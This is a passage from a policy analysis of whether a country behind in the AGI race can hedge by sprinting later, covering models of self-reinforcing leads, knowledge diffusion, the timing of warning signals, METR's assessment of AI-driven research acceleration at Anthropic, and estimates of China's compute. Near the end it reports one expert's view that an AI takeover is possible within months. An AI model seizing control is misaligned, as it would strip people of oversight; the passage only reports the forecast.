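The countries in the model can both deploy AGI, whereas a hedger has to decide whether to begin an expensive project that may fail. If a sprint has a probability q of making the country the leader, and the country pays for it either way, the preemption threshold becomes I/(q(1 − 2S)π). With the worked example's 35 percent chance, and no share for the follower, the threshold rises from 2 to about 5.7, so preemption is less attractive to a country that will probably lose.

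More seriously, D drops out only if the follower's choice doesn't affect the chance of a catastrophe. Tan assumes that AGI becomes safer the longer its developers work on safety. Suppose that each year of this work halves the remaining risk, so that π is 0.5 after one year and about 0.65 after 18 months. If a follower's restraint led the leader to take the extra six months, the follower's expected loss from a catastrophe would fall from 5 to about 3.5. When AGI is worth 4, a country that rushes to go first expects to lose 4, so it would do better to hold back. This calculation assumes that the leader would use the extra time for safety, which isn't guaranteed.

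The model therefore gives a strong reason not to hold back in the last stretch of a race between near equals, but a much weaker reason for a country several months behind to start sprinting.

### When a lead feeds on itself

Second place may also become less valuable over time. If the leader uses its advantage to grow faster, a follower that begins with a decent share could end up with almost nothing. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, examined when this would happen. The study, from the American research organization RAND, models a leading and a following economy after the arrival of AGI that can do any job a person can. It tracks the gaps between them:

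- **Technology:** The gap in the quality of AI widens as the leader learns from using AI more. It may also widen by itself, if better AI speeds up AI research, or narrow by itself, as knowledge spreads to the follower.
- **Deployment:** The gap in how widely the two economies use AI widens when the leader has better technology and narrows as the follower adopts AI too. A shortage of hardware holds it back.
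- **Hardware:** The gap in computing infrastructure widens when the leader invests some of its extra income and narrows as the follower builds its own.
- **Income:** This gap is a weighted combination of the gaps in technology, deployment and ordinary capital.

An economy can pull away without AI that improves itself. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink by 20 percent a year on their own, and the leader has plenty of hardware. In Sytsma's equations, the gaps widen instead if the effect of deployment on technology multiplied by the effect of technology on deployment is greater than 0.04, the product of the two rates. Two effects of just over 0.2 each would be enough. When hardware is scarce, a similar loop can run through investment, as the leader's higher income pays for more data centers than the follower can afford.

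Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, and drew most of the inputs at random from wide ranges. The leader got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, which then faded. Investment responded to productivity quickly in half the runs and slowly in the others.

The economies were on course to converge in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within the 20 years. The length of the head start had little effect on whether the economies converged, but it affected how far apart they ended up. With fast investment, the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46 percent with a three-month head start to 62 percent with a two-year one. Being only a few months behind is little reassurance for a follower if the leader's advantage is self-reinforcing.

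### Acting after the gap has opened

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower acts late. For every run that reached a hundredfold gap, the simulation went back to the moment when the leader's income was five times the follower's and applied measures against the leader from then on. "Denial" combines tight controls on advanced chips with restrictions on supply chains and new infrastructure. "Containment" tries to stop other countries from adopting the leader's AI. The table gives the share of runs in which the measures prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years:

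| Measures | Self-reinforcing AI progress | No self-reinforcing AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

If AI progress reinforces itself, even strong denial at this stage usually fails, and failed attempts delay the hundredfold gap by only 1.3 years on average. Starting while the gap is still small helps somewhat, with strong denial then working in about a quarter of these runs. Without self-reinforcing progress, a follower can act late and still have a good chance of avoiding the worst outcome.

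These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. The technology gap's own growth rate, before any effect from deployment, could be anywhere from −30 to +50 percent a year, so progress is self-reinforcing in five-eighths of the range. The upper limit comes from estimates of how much AI could speed up software research, combined with assumptions that half of software progress counts and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting lead. Sytsma had no evidence for the sizes of the two effects that link technology and deployment, and used every value from 0 to 1 for each. When hardware isn't scarce, two numbers drawn that way are large enough to make the gaps widen about 65 percent of the time, even if the gaps would otherwise shrink as fast as the ranges allow. A high rate of divergence was therefore close to guaranteed in that case.

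The results also depend on how strong the measures are assumed to be. Strong denial lowers the technology gap's own growth rate by 6 percentage points, but that rate can be as high as 50 percent, so it isn't surprising that the measures seldom work. The encouraging 92.8 percent is based on only about 80 runs, because 96 percent of the runs with a hundredfold gap had self-reinforcing progress. Sytsma also notes that if the follower caught up faster when it was further behind, the gap would stop growing at some very large size.

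For a hedger, the main problem with these results is that the measures only slow the leader down. They resemble American export controls on China much more than anything China could easily do to the United States. A sprint would instead narrow the gaps by improving the follower's own technology and hardware, and Sytsma didn't simulate one.

Under the equations, if the technology gap grows by itself at 25 percent a year, a sprint that halves it would be undone in a little under three years. Any help that the leader gets from deployment would shorten that time. As in a steep contest, coming close isn't enough, because only a sprint that closed the whole gap would remove the leader's advantage.

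A fivefold income gap is also an extremely late trigger, and a government with a working hedge should have acted years earlier on evidence about AI itself. The results therefore count most strongly against a plan to wait until AGI shows up in economic statistics.

### How a follower gains ground

*Agreements Have a Clock* is about agreements to pause AI development, but its month-by-month model of a follower catching up is useful on its own. The follower's monthly progress is a + δG, where a is its progress from its own research, G is the capability gap between it and the leader, and δ is the fraction of that gap that knowledge from the leader closes each month, which the paper calls diffusion.

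Diffusion is strong when the follower is far behind and disappears as the gap closes. If the leader stopped completely and the follower's own research continued at a constant pace, the follower would catch up after ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months, which is always longer than its lag. If diffusion supplies 58 percent of the follower's progress at the start, catching up takes one and a half times the lag. At 80 percent it takes twice the lag, and at 94 percent three times.

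In the paper's main scenario, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Diffusion closes about 11 percent of the gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. These figures are illustrative. The lag and the catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the share due to diffusion follows from them.

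The leader is unlikely to stop. If it advances at a constant speed v, the gap approaches (v − a)/δ. A follower whose own research is slower than the leader's therefore never catches up, although faster diffusion narrows the gap. This is probably the best formal argument against relying on fast following, because a country can keep a steady lag for years without gaining any ability to take the lead.

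In the main scenario, the follower's own research would progress at 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same date and level of capability. The paper assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace, so a country could reach this pace with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. It would need almost 60 times as much compute to match the leader's research capacity.

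China is probably in a better position than that. According to the figures from Bogaart and colleagues in the first section, it has received about 14 percent as much AI compute as the United States since 2022. Under the paper's rule, that would support research at about 37 percent of the American pace, if both countries put similar shares of their compute into research. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the main scenario understates what China could do by itself.

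### A steady lag near the finish

A six-month lag also becomes more serious as progress accelerates. *Agreements Have a Clock* measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI automates the engineering of AI systems, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to cover this range, about 15 for the first half and three for the second. If a follower took the same path exactly six months later, the lag would stay constant, but the follower would be at about 0.29 when the leader reached 1.

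Even more discouraging for followers, the paper finds that the leader can stop for 36 months and still finish first. The follower continues and overtakes it, but the leader restarts and finishes in month 39.6. By then the leader has accumulated much more compute, and the follower no longer has anyone to learn from.

However, this result assumes that the follower's research stays at 13 percent of the leader's pace. That describes a permanent follower. The purpose of a sprint is to raise that percentage, and the paper shows how much difference it could make. The following figures are for a follower that is six months behind a leader that has stopped:

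| Follower's own research, relative to the leader's pace | Share of initial progress from diffusion | Months to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 |
| 71% | 0% | 6.0 |
| 100% | 0% | 4.4 |

A follower with as much research capacity as the leader can reach the leader's current position in less time than its lag, because compute has grown in the meantime. If the leader continues at full speed, a follower without any diffusion needs 71 percent of the leader's research capacity to hold its lag at six months. With equal capacity, its lag would shrink to about two months by the time the leader finished, but it would never draw level. To overtake, the follower would need more capacity than the leader, better ideas, or a leader that slows down.

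The leader can also reduce diffusion, for example by protecting its research better, so a hedger that gets most of its progress from the leader is relying on something the leader partly controls. Halving diffusion would lengthen the follower's catch-up time in the main scenario from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research by a quarter, roughly what hardware restrictions might do, would lengthen it to 13.5 months.

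### The hedger's reply

A hedger can accept all of these models and still defend its strategy, because the models' conclusions depend on how much the follower gets, how quickly knowledge spreads and how fast AI progresses near the end of the race, and nobody knows any of these with confidence.

A hedger who is unsure what share the follower would get can include that doubt in Tan's formula. Suppose a government sees a 20 percent chance that the follower would get nothing and an 80 percent chance that it would get half. The expected share is 0.4, so the preemption threshold in the example is 10 rather than 2. This government might reasonably wait in situations where a government certain that the winner takes all would race. Racers tend to reply that losing everything is too terrible to average with ordinary outcomes. That is a serious point about national survival, but it also applies to the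 catastrophe that a faster race might cause.

Recent history supports the hedger's view that knowledge spreads quickly from leaders to followers. Chinese companies have stayed within several months of the frontier with far less compute, which would be hard to explain otherwise. But this is better evidence about the past few years than about the last stage before AGI, when the leaders would have the strongest reasons to keep their best systems and methods to themselves.

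Sytsma's advice also suits a hedger better than the simulations might suggest. Sytsma recommends that governments watch for signs that a lead has begun to reinforce itself and have options ready so that they can act quickly. This is close to a hedged follower strategy with an early trigger. However, Sytsma declines to recommend a policy to any country and warns that a government that waits for definitive evidence may act too late.

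The hedger's reply is weakest on speed. The 18 months in *Agreements Have a Clock* is a scenario, and the forecasts the paper cites for the same period have medians of nine to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. If the period lasts five years, a country could see AI automating AI research, order a sprint and have time to finish it. If it lasts 18 months, a sprint that needs three years has to begin at least 18 months before the period does, when AI can't yet automate the engineering of AI systems and the government has much less evidence to act on.

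## Whether the evidence would come in time

A follower whose sprint takes three years can't wait for evidence that arrives 18 months before the finish. More generally, a hedge works only if this condition holds:

Time to notice + time to decide + time to build + time to catch up < time until the leader's advantage is decisive

Both sides of the condition start when the leader's research begins to produce the decisive advantage, even if nobody outside knows it yet. Suppose a government takes nine months to notice, three to decide, 12 to build what it lacks and 12 to catch up, for a total of 36 months. If the leader needs 18 months, the hedge fails even if the government could build everything overnight, because the other steps take 24 months.

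Preparation shortens most of these steps. A government can decide faster if it has agreed on a trigger in advance, and build faster if it has chips and power ready. Laboratories near the frontier have less catching up to do. Noticing is harder to speed up because it depends largely on what the leader lets others see.

### When money can buy progress

Noticing too early is also a problem, because a sprint ordered before the science is ready wastes money. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, introduced the idea of a "runway" to AGI, which the field reaches once researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and the remaining work divides into engineering tasks that many people can do at the same time. Before then, a huge budget achieves little. Levin and Maas point out that the United States could have spent 40 percent of its GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932 and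 probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew which problems to spend the money on.

They based their idea of a sprint on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, each of which took about 0.4 percent of American GDP at its peak. In 2020 that was roughly $80 billion a year. They described three possible situations:

- The runway exists, but more basic research has to come first. Levin and Maas thought this the most likely.
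- The field is already on the runway, perhaps because existing methods need only more computing power and data.
- There is no runway. AGI arrives through one last discovery that is cheap to put into practice, so a large budget never helps much.

The last of these is the worst for a hedger because it would get no warning. If the discovery leaked, the hedger's chips might still be useful, because it could apply the new method to systems it already had.

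Levin and Maas argued the behavior of well-informed people was the best available evidence. In 2020 no AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year, and hardly any leading researchers claimed to have a full plan for AGI. They suggested watching for a laboratory that suddenly sought and attracted far more money, since this would imply the laboratory had found productive ways to spend it.

That has now happened on a scale they thought only a few rich governments could afford. Four American companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, about eight times the paper's figure for a sprint, although much of it will pay for serving customers. With spending this high, either the field is on the runway or many investors believe it is.

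Spending is a poor trigger by itself, however, because it also rises when AI sells well. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated in the spring of 2026 that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Total revenue can accelerate like this even if no company grows faster, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's share of the total was rising.

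Governments have also misjudged how close AGI was. The US defense research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on a program that pursued something like AGI. Levin and Maas describe it as a sprint that began far too early.

### How much evidence a skeptic needs

A government's response to a warning depends on what it believed beforehand. Suppose that some signal appears in 80 percent of the worlds where AGI will be decisive and in 10 percent of the worlds where it won't. If p is the government's probability before the signal, its probability afterwards is:

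0.8p / (0.8p + 0.1(1 − p))

The signal multiplies the odds by eight. The table shows the effect on three governments. The last column shows the result if a government sees one signal, then looks for a second, independent one and does not find it.

| Starting probability | After one signal | After two signals | After one signal and one absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 77% | 9% |
| 10% | 47% | 88% | 16% |
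| 20% | 67% | 94% | 31% |

With the costs in the earlier worked example, a sprint is worth ordering when the probability is above about 37 percent. One signal is enough to reach that level if the government starts above about 7 percent, so a government that starts at 20 percent can act on one signal, but one that starts at 5 percent has to wait for another.

Waiting for a second signal has advantages even for the government at 20 percent, since it avoids most false alarms. But the delay may reduce the sprint's chance of success. In the example, this government should wait only if its chance would still be at least 33 percent when the second signal came, compared with 35 percent now. Almost any serious delay would lower the chance by more than those two percentage points.

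The skeptical government has no such choice, and its position gets worse as time passes. If the sprint's chance of success falls to 25 percent, it needs to be 52 percent sure that AGI is decisive. At 15 percent, it needs to be 87 percent sure, so even two signals would not be enough.

A government that puts the chance of a decisive world at 5 percent may still have reason to keep the capacity for a sprint. If it orders a sprint only after two signals, it will sprint in 64 percent of decisive worlds and 1 percent of the others. Under the example's assumptions, that option is worth about 5.8, much less than the 15 that the preparations cost. But if near-frontier work earns back 10 of the 15, as in the earlier calculation, the remaining cost is 5 and the option is just worth keeping. If the work earns back all 15, the option costs nothing.

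These calculations also assume that the signals are independent and strong. If a signal appears in 80 percent of decisive worlds but in 40 percent of the others, it raises a 5 percent probability only to about 10 percent, and a 20 percent probability to about 33 percent. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research may well be this weak, because research could speed up a lot without giving anyone a decisive advantage.

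### The candidates in 2026

The most detailed evidence of such a speed-up is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, access to internal data and staff for 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

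The estimate is based partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. However, Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4.

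METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI assistance, although it thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling would imply for researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capabilities depend on training compute and on methods that get more out of the same compute. If compute grows no faster than before, the whole speedup has to come from methods. Methods would have to improve three times as fast as before if the two used to contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if compute contributed half as much as methods.

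Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the pace of progress rises only with the square root of the work, so progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work. Good ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to 10 times as much work.

Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. That is surprisingly close but deserves little weight. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report in May for relying on a staff survey, partly because people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

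Cotra compares the effect of internal models to giving each researcher ten days of work for every day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring any number of people. If Cotra is right, a follower without such models might not match the speed of the leader's engineers even if it hired thousands of its own for the sprint.

Another possible trigger is a statement from Anthropic. Its safety policy has a threshold for when AI research makes two years' worth of normal progress in one, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. The company can meet the threshold by observing this pace or by expecting it. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced in an amended stock-market filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. It did not specify which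 models, how much acceleration it expected or when.

Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of its own progress. In October it reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In an interview that The News International reported on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. He may have been referring to newer work than the October report covered, or speaking loosely.

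### What an outside government could learn from them

A foreign government reading these documents would learn that a well-placed evaluator believes AI is speeding up research at one leading company, which is useful to know. But the government could not check the evaluator's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other developers go faster, and a follower is the kind of developer it meant.

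The government would also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. METR's estimate and Anthropic's announcement came out within a week of each other and both draw on Anthropic's internal data, so they are much closer to one signal than two. A similar finding from Google DeepMind would have been more independent, but its October report looks more like the absence of a signal, as in the table's last column. If the signals were as strong as the example assumes, a government that started at 20 percent would now be at 31 percent and still holding back. Kavukcuoglu's remark might change its mind, but then it would be ordering a national mobilization partly because of an interview.

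Public summaries can also mislead a government that relies on a fixed threshold. In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that the true figure exceeded 2, although it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. Zinner reports that most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned toward thinking they hadn't.

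For a hedger, the dates matter more than whether the factor was slightly above or below 2. METR's estimate of faster progress from October 2025 became public in November 2026, about 13 months later. A government that began waiting for this kind of evidence at the start of an 18-month final stage would have about five months left when it arrived. Some outsiders were quicker. Todd was asking about an acceleration by the spring, when there was much less evidence for it.

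Secrecy caused only part of this delay. Anthropic warned investors on October 26 that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already happened. Much of its evidence lags, since a benchmark score measures the results of research done months earlier. A follower can't expect to notice a change through public reports before the company itself does.

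### How a lead can grow unseen

Companies use their newest models internally before they release them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a model of what this delay allows. Two companies have agreed to develop AI no faster than safety research advances, at a speed g that is less than their maximum speed of 1. Each sees the other's models only after a fixed lag, L. If one company secretly moves at full speed, it gains 1 − g on its rival in every unit of time, so when the rival finds out, the lead is:

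L × (1 − g)

If the agreed speed is half the maximum and the lag is six months, the hidden lead is worth three months of full-speed work. The rival can't close that gap by racing, because both companies have the same maximum speed. A follower with fewer chips than the leader would keep falling further behind even after it found out.

The model is about companies that have agreed to slow down, although Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A hedger faces a simpler version of the problem, in which the leader's unseen progress equals the lag multiplied by the leader's speed, so it doubles if the leader's speed doubles.

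With a short lag this isn't very serious. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview about six weeks before its launch. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, six weeks of hidden progress is about 1.6 points, and at twice that rate it is 3.2. With a six-month lag, doubling the rate would raise the hidden progress from 7 points to 14, which is a year of progress at the old rate. A follower that believed it was six months behind could then be 18 months behind, measured at the old rate.

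The lag can also hide the change in speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The scores of Anthropic's internal models rule that out. A government that tracks the frontier through public releases, as most published estimates of China's lag do, might have concluded that nothing unusual was happening.

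In the model, the lag is fixed, but a leader can choose to lengthen it. A company that expected its next system to be decisive would have good reason to delay the release and use the system for its own research, which would lengthen the lag when the hedger most needed it to be short.

### Whether the secrets would keep

A hedger can reply that companies are bad at keeping secrets. People change jobs and talk to former colleagues, and governments have spies. Levin and Maas expected that even a secret state project would at least start persistent rumors, given how open AI research was in 2020. The field is less open now, but thousands of people work at the leading laboratories, and an acceleration that changed their daily work would be hard to hide completely.

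The companies also publish a surprising amount. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, but said that AI can't yet design and build its own successor. Anthropic makes filings because it wants to sell shares to the public, and investors can sue over misleading statements. METR's work shortens the lag too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites METR as an example of an evaluator that could make internal progress visible before release, which would help rivals trust each other's restraint.

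Espionage could help a follower more than any of this. A follower that stole the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report might learn both that research is accelerating and how to accelerate its own. It would then notice the acceleration sooner and catch up faster.

These are good reasons to think that a competent government would hear about a major acceleration within months, but weaker reasons to think that it would know how to interpret the news. METR saw the redacted evidence and reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain how to interpret it as a whole. A foreign intelligence service with stolen files would have the same difficulty, and would also have to worry about whether the files were genuine. Even the public figure for code is hard to interpret. A government that took eight times as much code to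 mean eight times as much progress would have been badly wrong.

Experts who follow the subject closely were also surprised. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. After METR published, many forecasters moved their dates forward but still disagreed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months, that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and that there are many skeptics. A government asking for expert advice in November would have heard support for an immediate sprint, a slower buildup and no change at all.

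So a government would probably learn from leaks that something is happening, but not be sure enough to pay for a sprint. A skeptical government is the most exposed, because it needs the most evidence and therefore acts last.

### Acting on the first signal

The skeptic can do better if it can order part of the sprint while it waits for more evidence. Suppose the government that started at 5 percent has seen one signal and is now at 30 percent. If it waits for a second signal before doing anything, the delay will cut the sprint's chance of success from 35 percent to 25 percent. If it immediately spends 20 of the sprint's 130 on whatever takes longest to obtain, the chance stays at 35 percent.

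There is about a 31 percent chance that the second signal will appear, and a 24 percent chance that it will appear and be right, so the expected value of the early spending is about 24. The government wastes the 20 if the second signal never comes, for an expected loss of about 14. Starting early is therefore the better choice, even though a full sprint would be a mistake.

This helps only if a fairly small early payment saves the time. Money can reserve factory capacity or start work on a power line, but it may not buy chips that foreign governments refuse to sell. A follower in that position would have to place its early orders before seeing any signal, when, at 5 percent, it would have little reason to pay for them.

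## Whether the computing power could be assembled

A sprint would run on the chips a country already has and the new ones that arrive during it. China has a respectable stock, but its flow of new chips is tiny compared with that of the United States. A Chinese surge is therefore much more plausible in the first year of a sprint than in the third.

Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents, a unit based on the calculating speed of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. The unit leaves out memory, networking and software, so it tends to overstate how capable Chinese chips are.

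### The chips China already has

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5 to 15 percent, mostly because they count different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives just over 5 percent for the end of 2025, counting only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers bought openly. Including smuggled chips and the output of smaller Chinese chipmakers would raise the share to roughly 10 percent, which matches Epoch's newer count from customs records. Including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries would add about five more percentage points.

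ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up all of these sources:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Imported legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that leading chip designers had sold worldwide. ChinaTalk separately worked backward from the compute that Chinese models need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident only about the order of magnitude. Official Chinese figures are lower. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a projection for the end of 2025 that converts to a little over a million H100-equivalents.

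Smuggling is especially hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations account for almost 300,000. The rest of the estimate depends largely on an assumption that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of what is smuggled.

The rented chips would be the least dependable part of the stock in a sprint. On November 15, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips through data centers in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A cautious planner in Beijing would count only the roughly 1.8 million chips inside China.

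### The chips that arrive each year

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal in computing power to about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia should ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch's ranges.

Part of that output depends on a stockpile that is running out. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor very quickly. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects them to use up the stockpile this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will contain Chinese-made HBM. Half will use slower memory, which Huawei designed for processing users' requests rather than for training.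 If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

In the short run, imports could help more. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong in early November. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so these chips have about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's output for the year. Beijing could let them in with a single decision. This reserve seems to be an unintended side effect of its import limits.

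The figure of 600,000 may be too high, since it comes from two anonymous people. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter ending October 25, and then stopped shipping them. That amount would buy fewer than 100,000 chips at $25,000 each, roughly the price in one smuggling case that Epoch lists. Most of the chips in Hong Kong would have to come from sales in other quarters, or from shipments that Nvidia hasn't yet counted as sales. Several large Chinese companies have each received about 10,000 H200s.

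### Doing more with less

A follower with less compute than the leader can compensate by putting a larger share of it into frontier research and training. Suppose the leader puts in 20 percent of its compute and a sprinting follower puts in 60 percent. The follower can then match the leader's effort with one third of the leader's total compute, because 60 percent of one third is 20 percent. In general, the fraction of the leader's compute that the follower needs is the leader's share divided by its own.

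The 20 percent figure is close to the share of American computing power that leading companies use for research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five leading American developers were using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users that year. If the others did the same, the five used about 3.1 million H100-equivalents for research, or 21 percent of the American total. The 60 percent figure is a guess at how much a determined government could take from other uses.

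The follower's position gets worse if the leader's stock grows faster. Suppose the leader's stock grows 2.7-fold each year and the follower's grows 1.8-fold. A follower that began with one third of the leader's total would have 22 percent of it after one year and 15 percent after two. Its research compute, which began equal to the leader's, would fall to two-thirds of the leader's after one year and to less than half after two.

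China doesn't have one third of the American total to begin with. The following table uses the different estimates of its share of world compute, with the American share at 72 percent:

| China's share of world compute | China's total relative to the US | Research compute in a sprint, relative to the US | The same after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 21% | 14% |
| 10% | 14% | 42% | 28% |
| 14% | 19% | 58% | 39% |

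Under the rule from *Agreements Have a Clock*, the middle estimate would let Chinese research run at about 65 percent of the American pace at the start of a sprint and 53 percent a year later, up from 37 percent without concentration. This is a large improvement, but a follower without diffusion needs 71 percent to hold a six-month lag.

The growth rates in this example are plausible. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's compute grew 2.6-fold in a year. Huawei's 2026 output would multiply the stock inside China by about 1.5, or by 1.8 if the chips in Hong Kong were also brought in. If the American stock grows at the world rate, its growth factor is 1.4 to 1.75 times China's. This estimate leaves out new smuggling and the smaller Chinese chipmakers, so the difference may be somewhat smaller.

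China looks much stronger compared with a single company. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and used about 870,000 of them for research. Sixty percent of the chips inside China would have come to 1.1 million H100-equivalents. On paper, a Chinese national project could have put more compute into research than OpenAI did.

That advantage is probably gone. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If its research compute also tripled, it is now about 2.6 million H100-equivalents. China could assemble about 1.6 million, or 2 million with the chips from Hong Kong.

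The United States could also concentrate its compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that a lot of the world's AI compute is outside the top laboratories, so the United States has latent capacity to sprint, and much more of it than China. If the United States also raised its share to 60 percent, China's research compute would fall back to 14 percent of the American level in the middle estimate. A Chinese surge therefore works best if the US government is slow to respond or can't redirect private companies' chips.

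### Why stored chips lose value

A government could also prepare by buying chips and keeping them in a warehouse. The chips would still work years later, but they would make up a smaller share of the world's compute. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong equal about 3 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If the world total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, they will equal 1.2 percent at the end of 2026 and 0.4 percent at the end of 2027. At $25,000 each, that many chips in storage would also tie up $15 billion while earning nothing.

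Stored parts can also become obsolete when newer chips can't use them. Much of the foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled is an older type that doesn't fit its new 950DT chip, so Epoch expects the company to use it in the previous model.

Chips in use become outdated as fast as chips in storage, but they earn money and give engineers practice in running large systems. Using them also improves the software. Epoch describes how Nvidia benefits when AI companies push its chips to their limits and expose faults that it can then fix. Huawei needs customers like these. A government that kept a million Huawei chips in storage would discover many of the faults in the first weeks of its sprint, when they would do the most harm.

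Using chips has drawbacks too, since they burn out and customers come to depend on them. Even so, a hedger should usually keep its chips in use and make sure it can take them back. The best reserve is probably chips used to do research or train models at a loss, because the government could redirect them without cutting anyone off.

### What it takes to join the chips

A country's total compute overstates what it can use for a single training run. In the usual method, groups of chips each process part of the data, then combine their results before starting the next step, so each step takes as long as the slowest group needs. If half the chips in a cluster run at full speed and half at half speed, and all get equal amounts of work, the cluster delivers only 67 percent of its combined power. Engineers can give the slower chips less work, but this makes the software harder to write.

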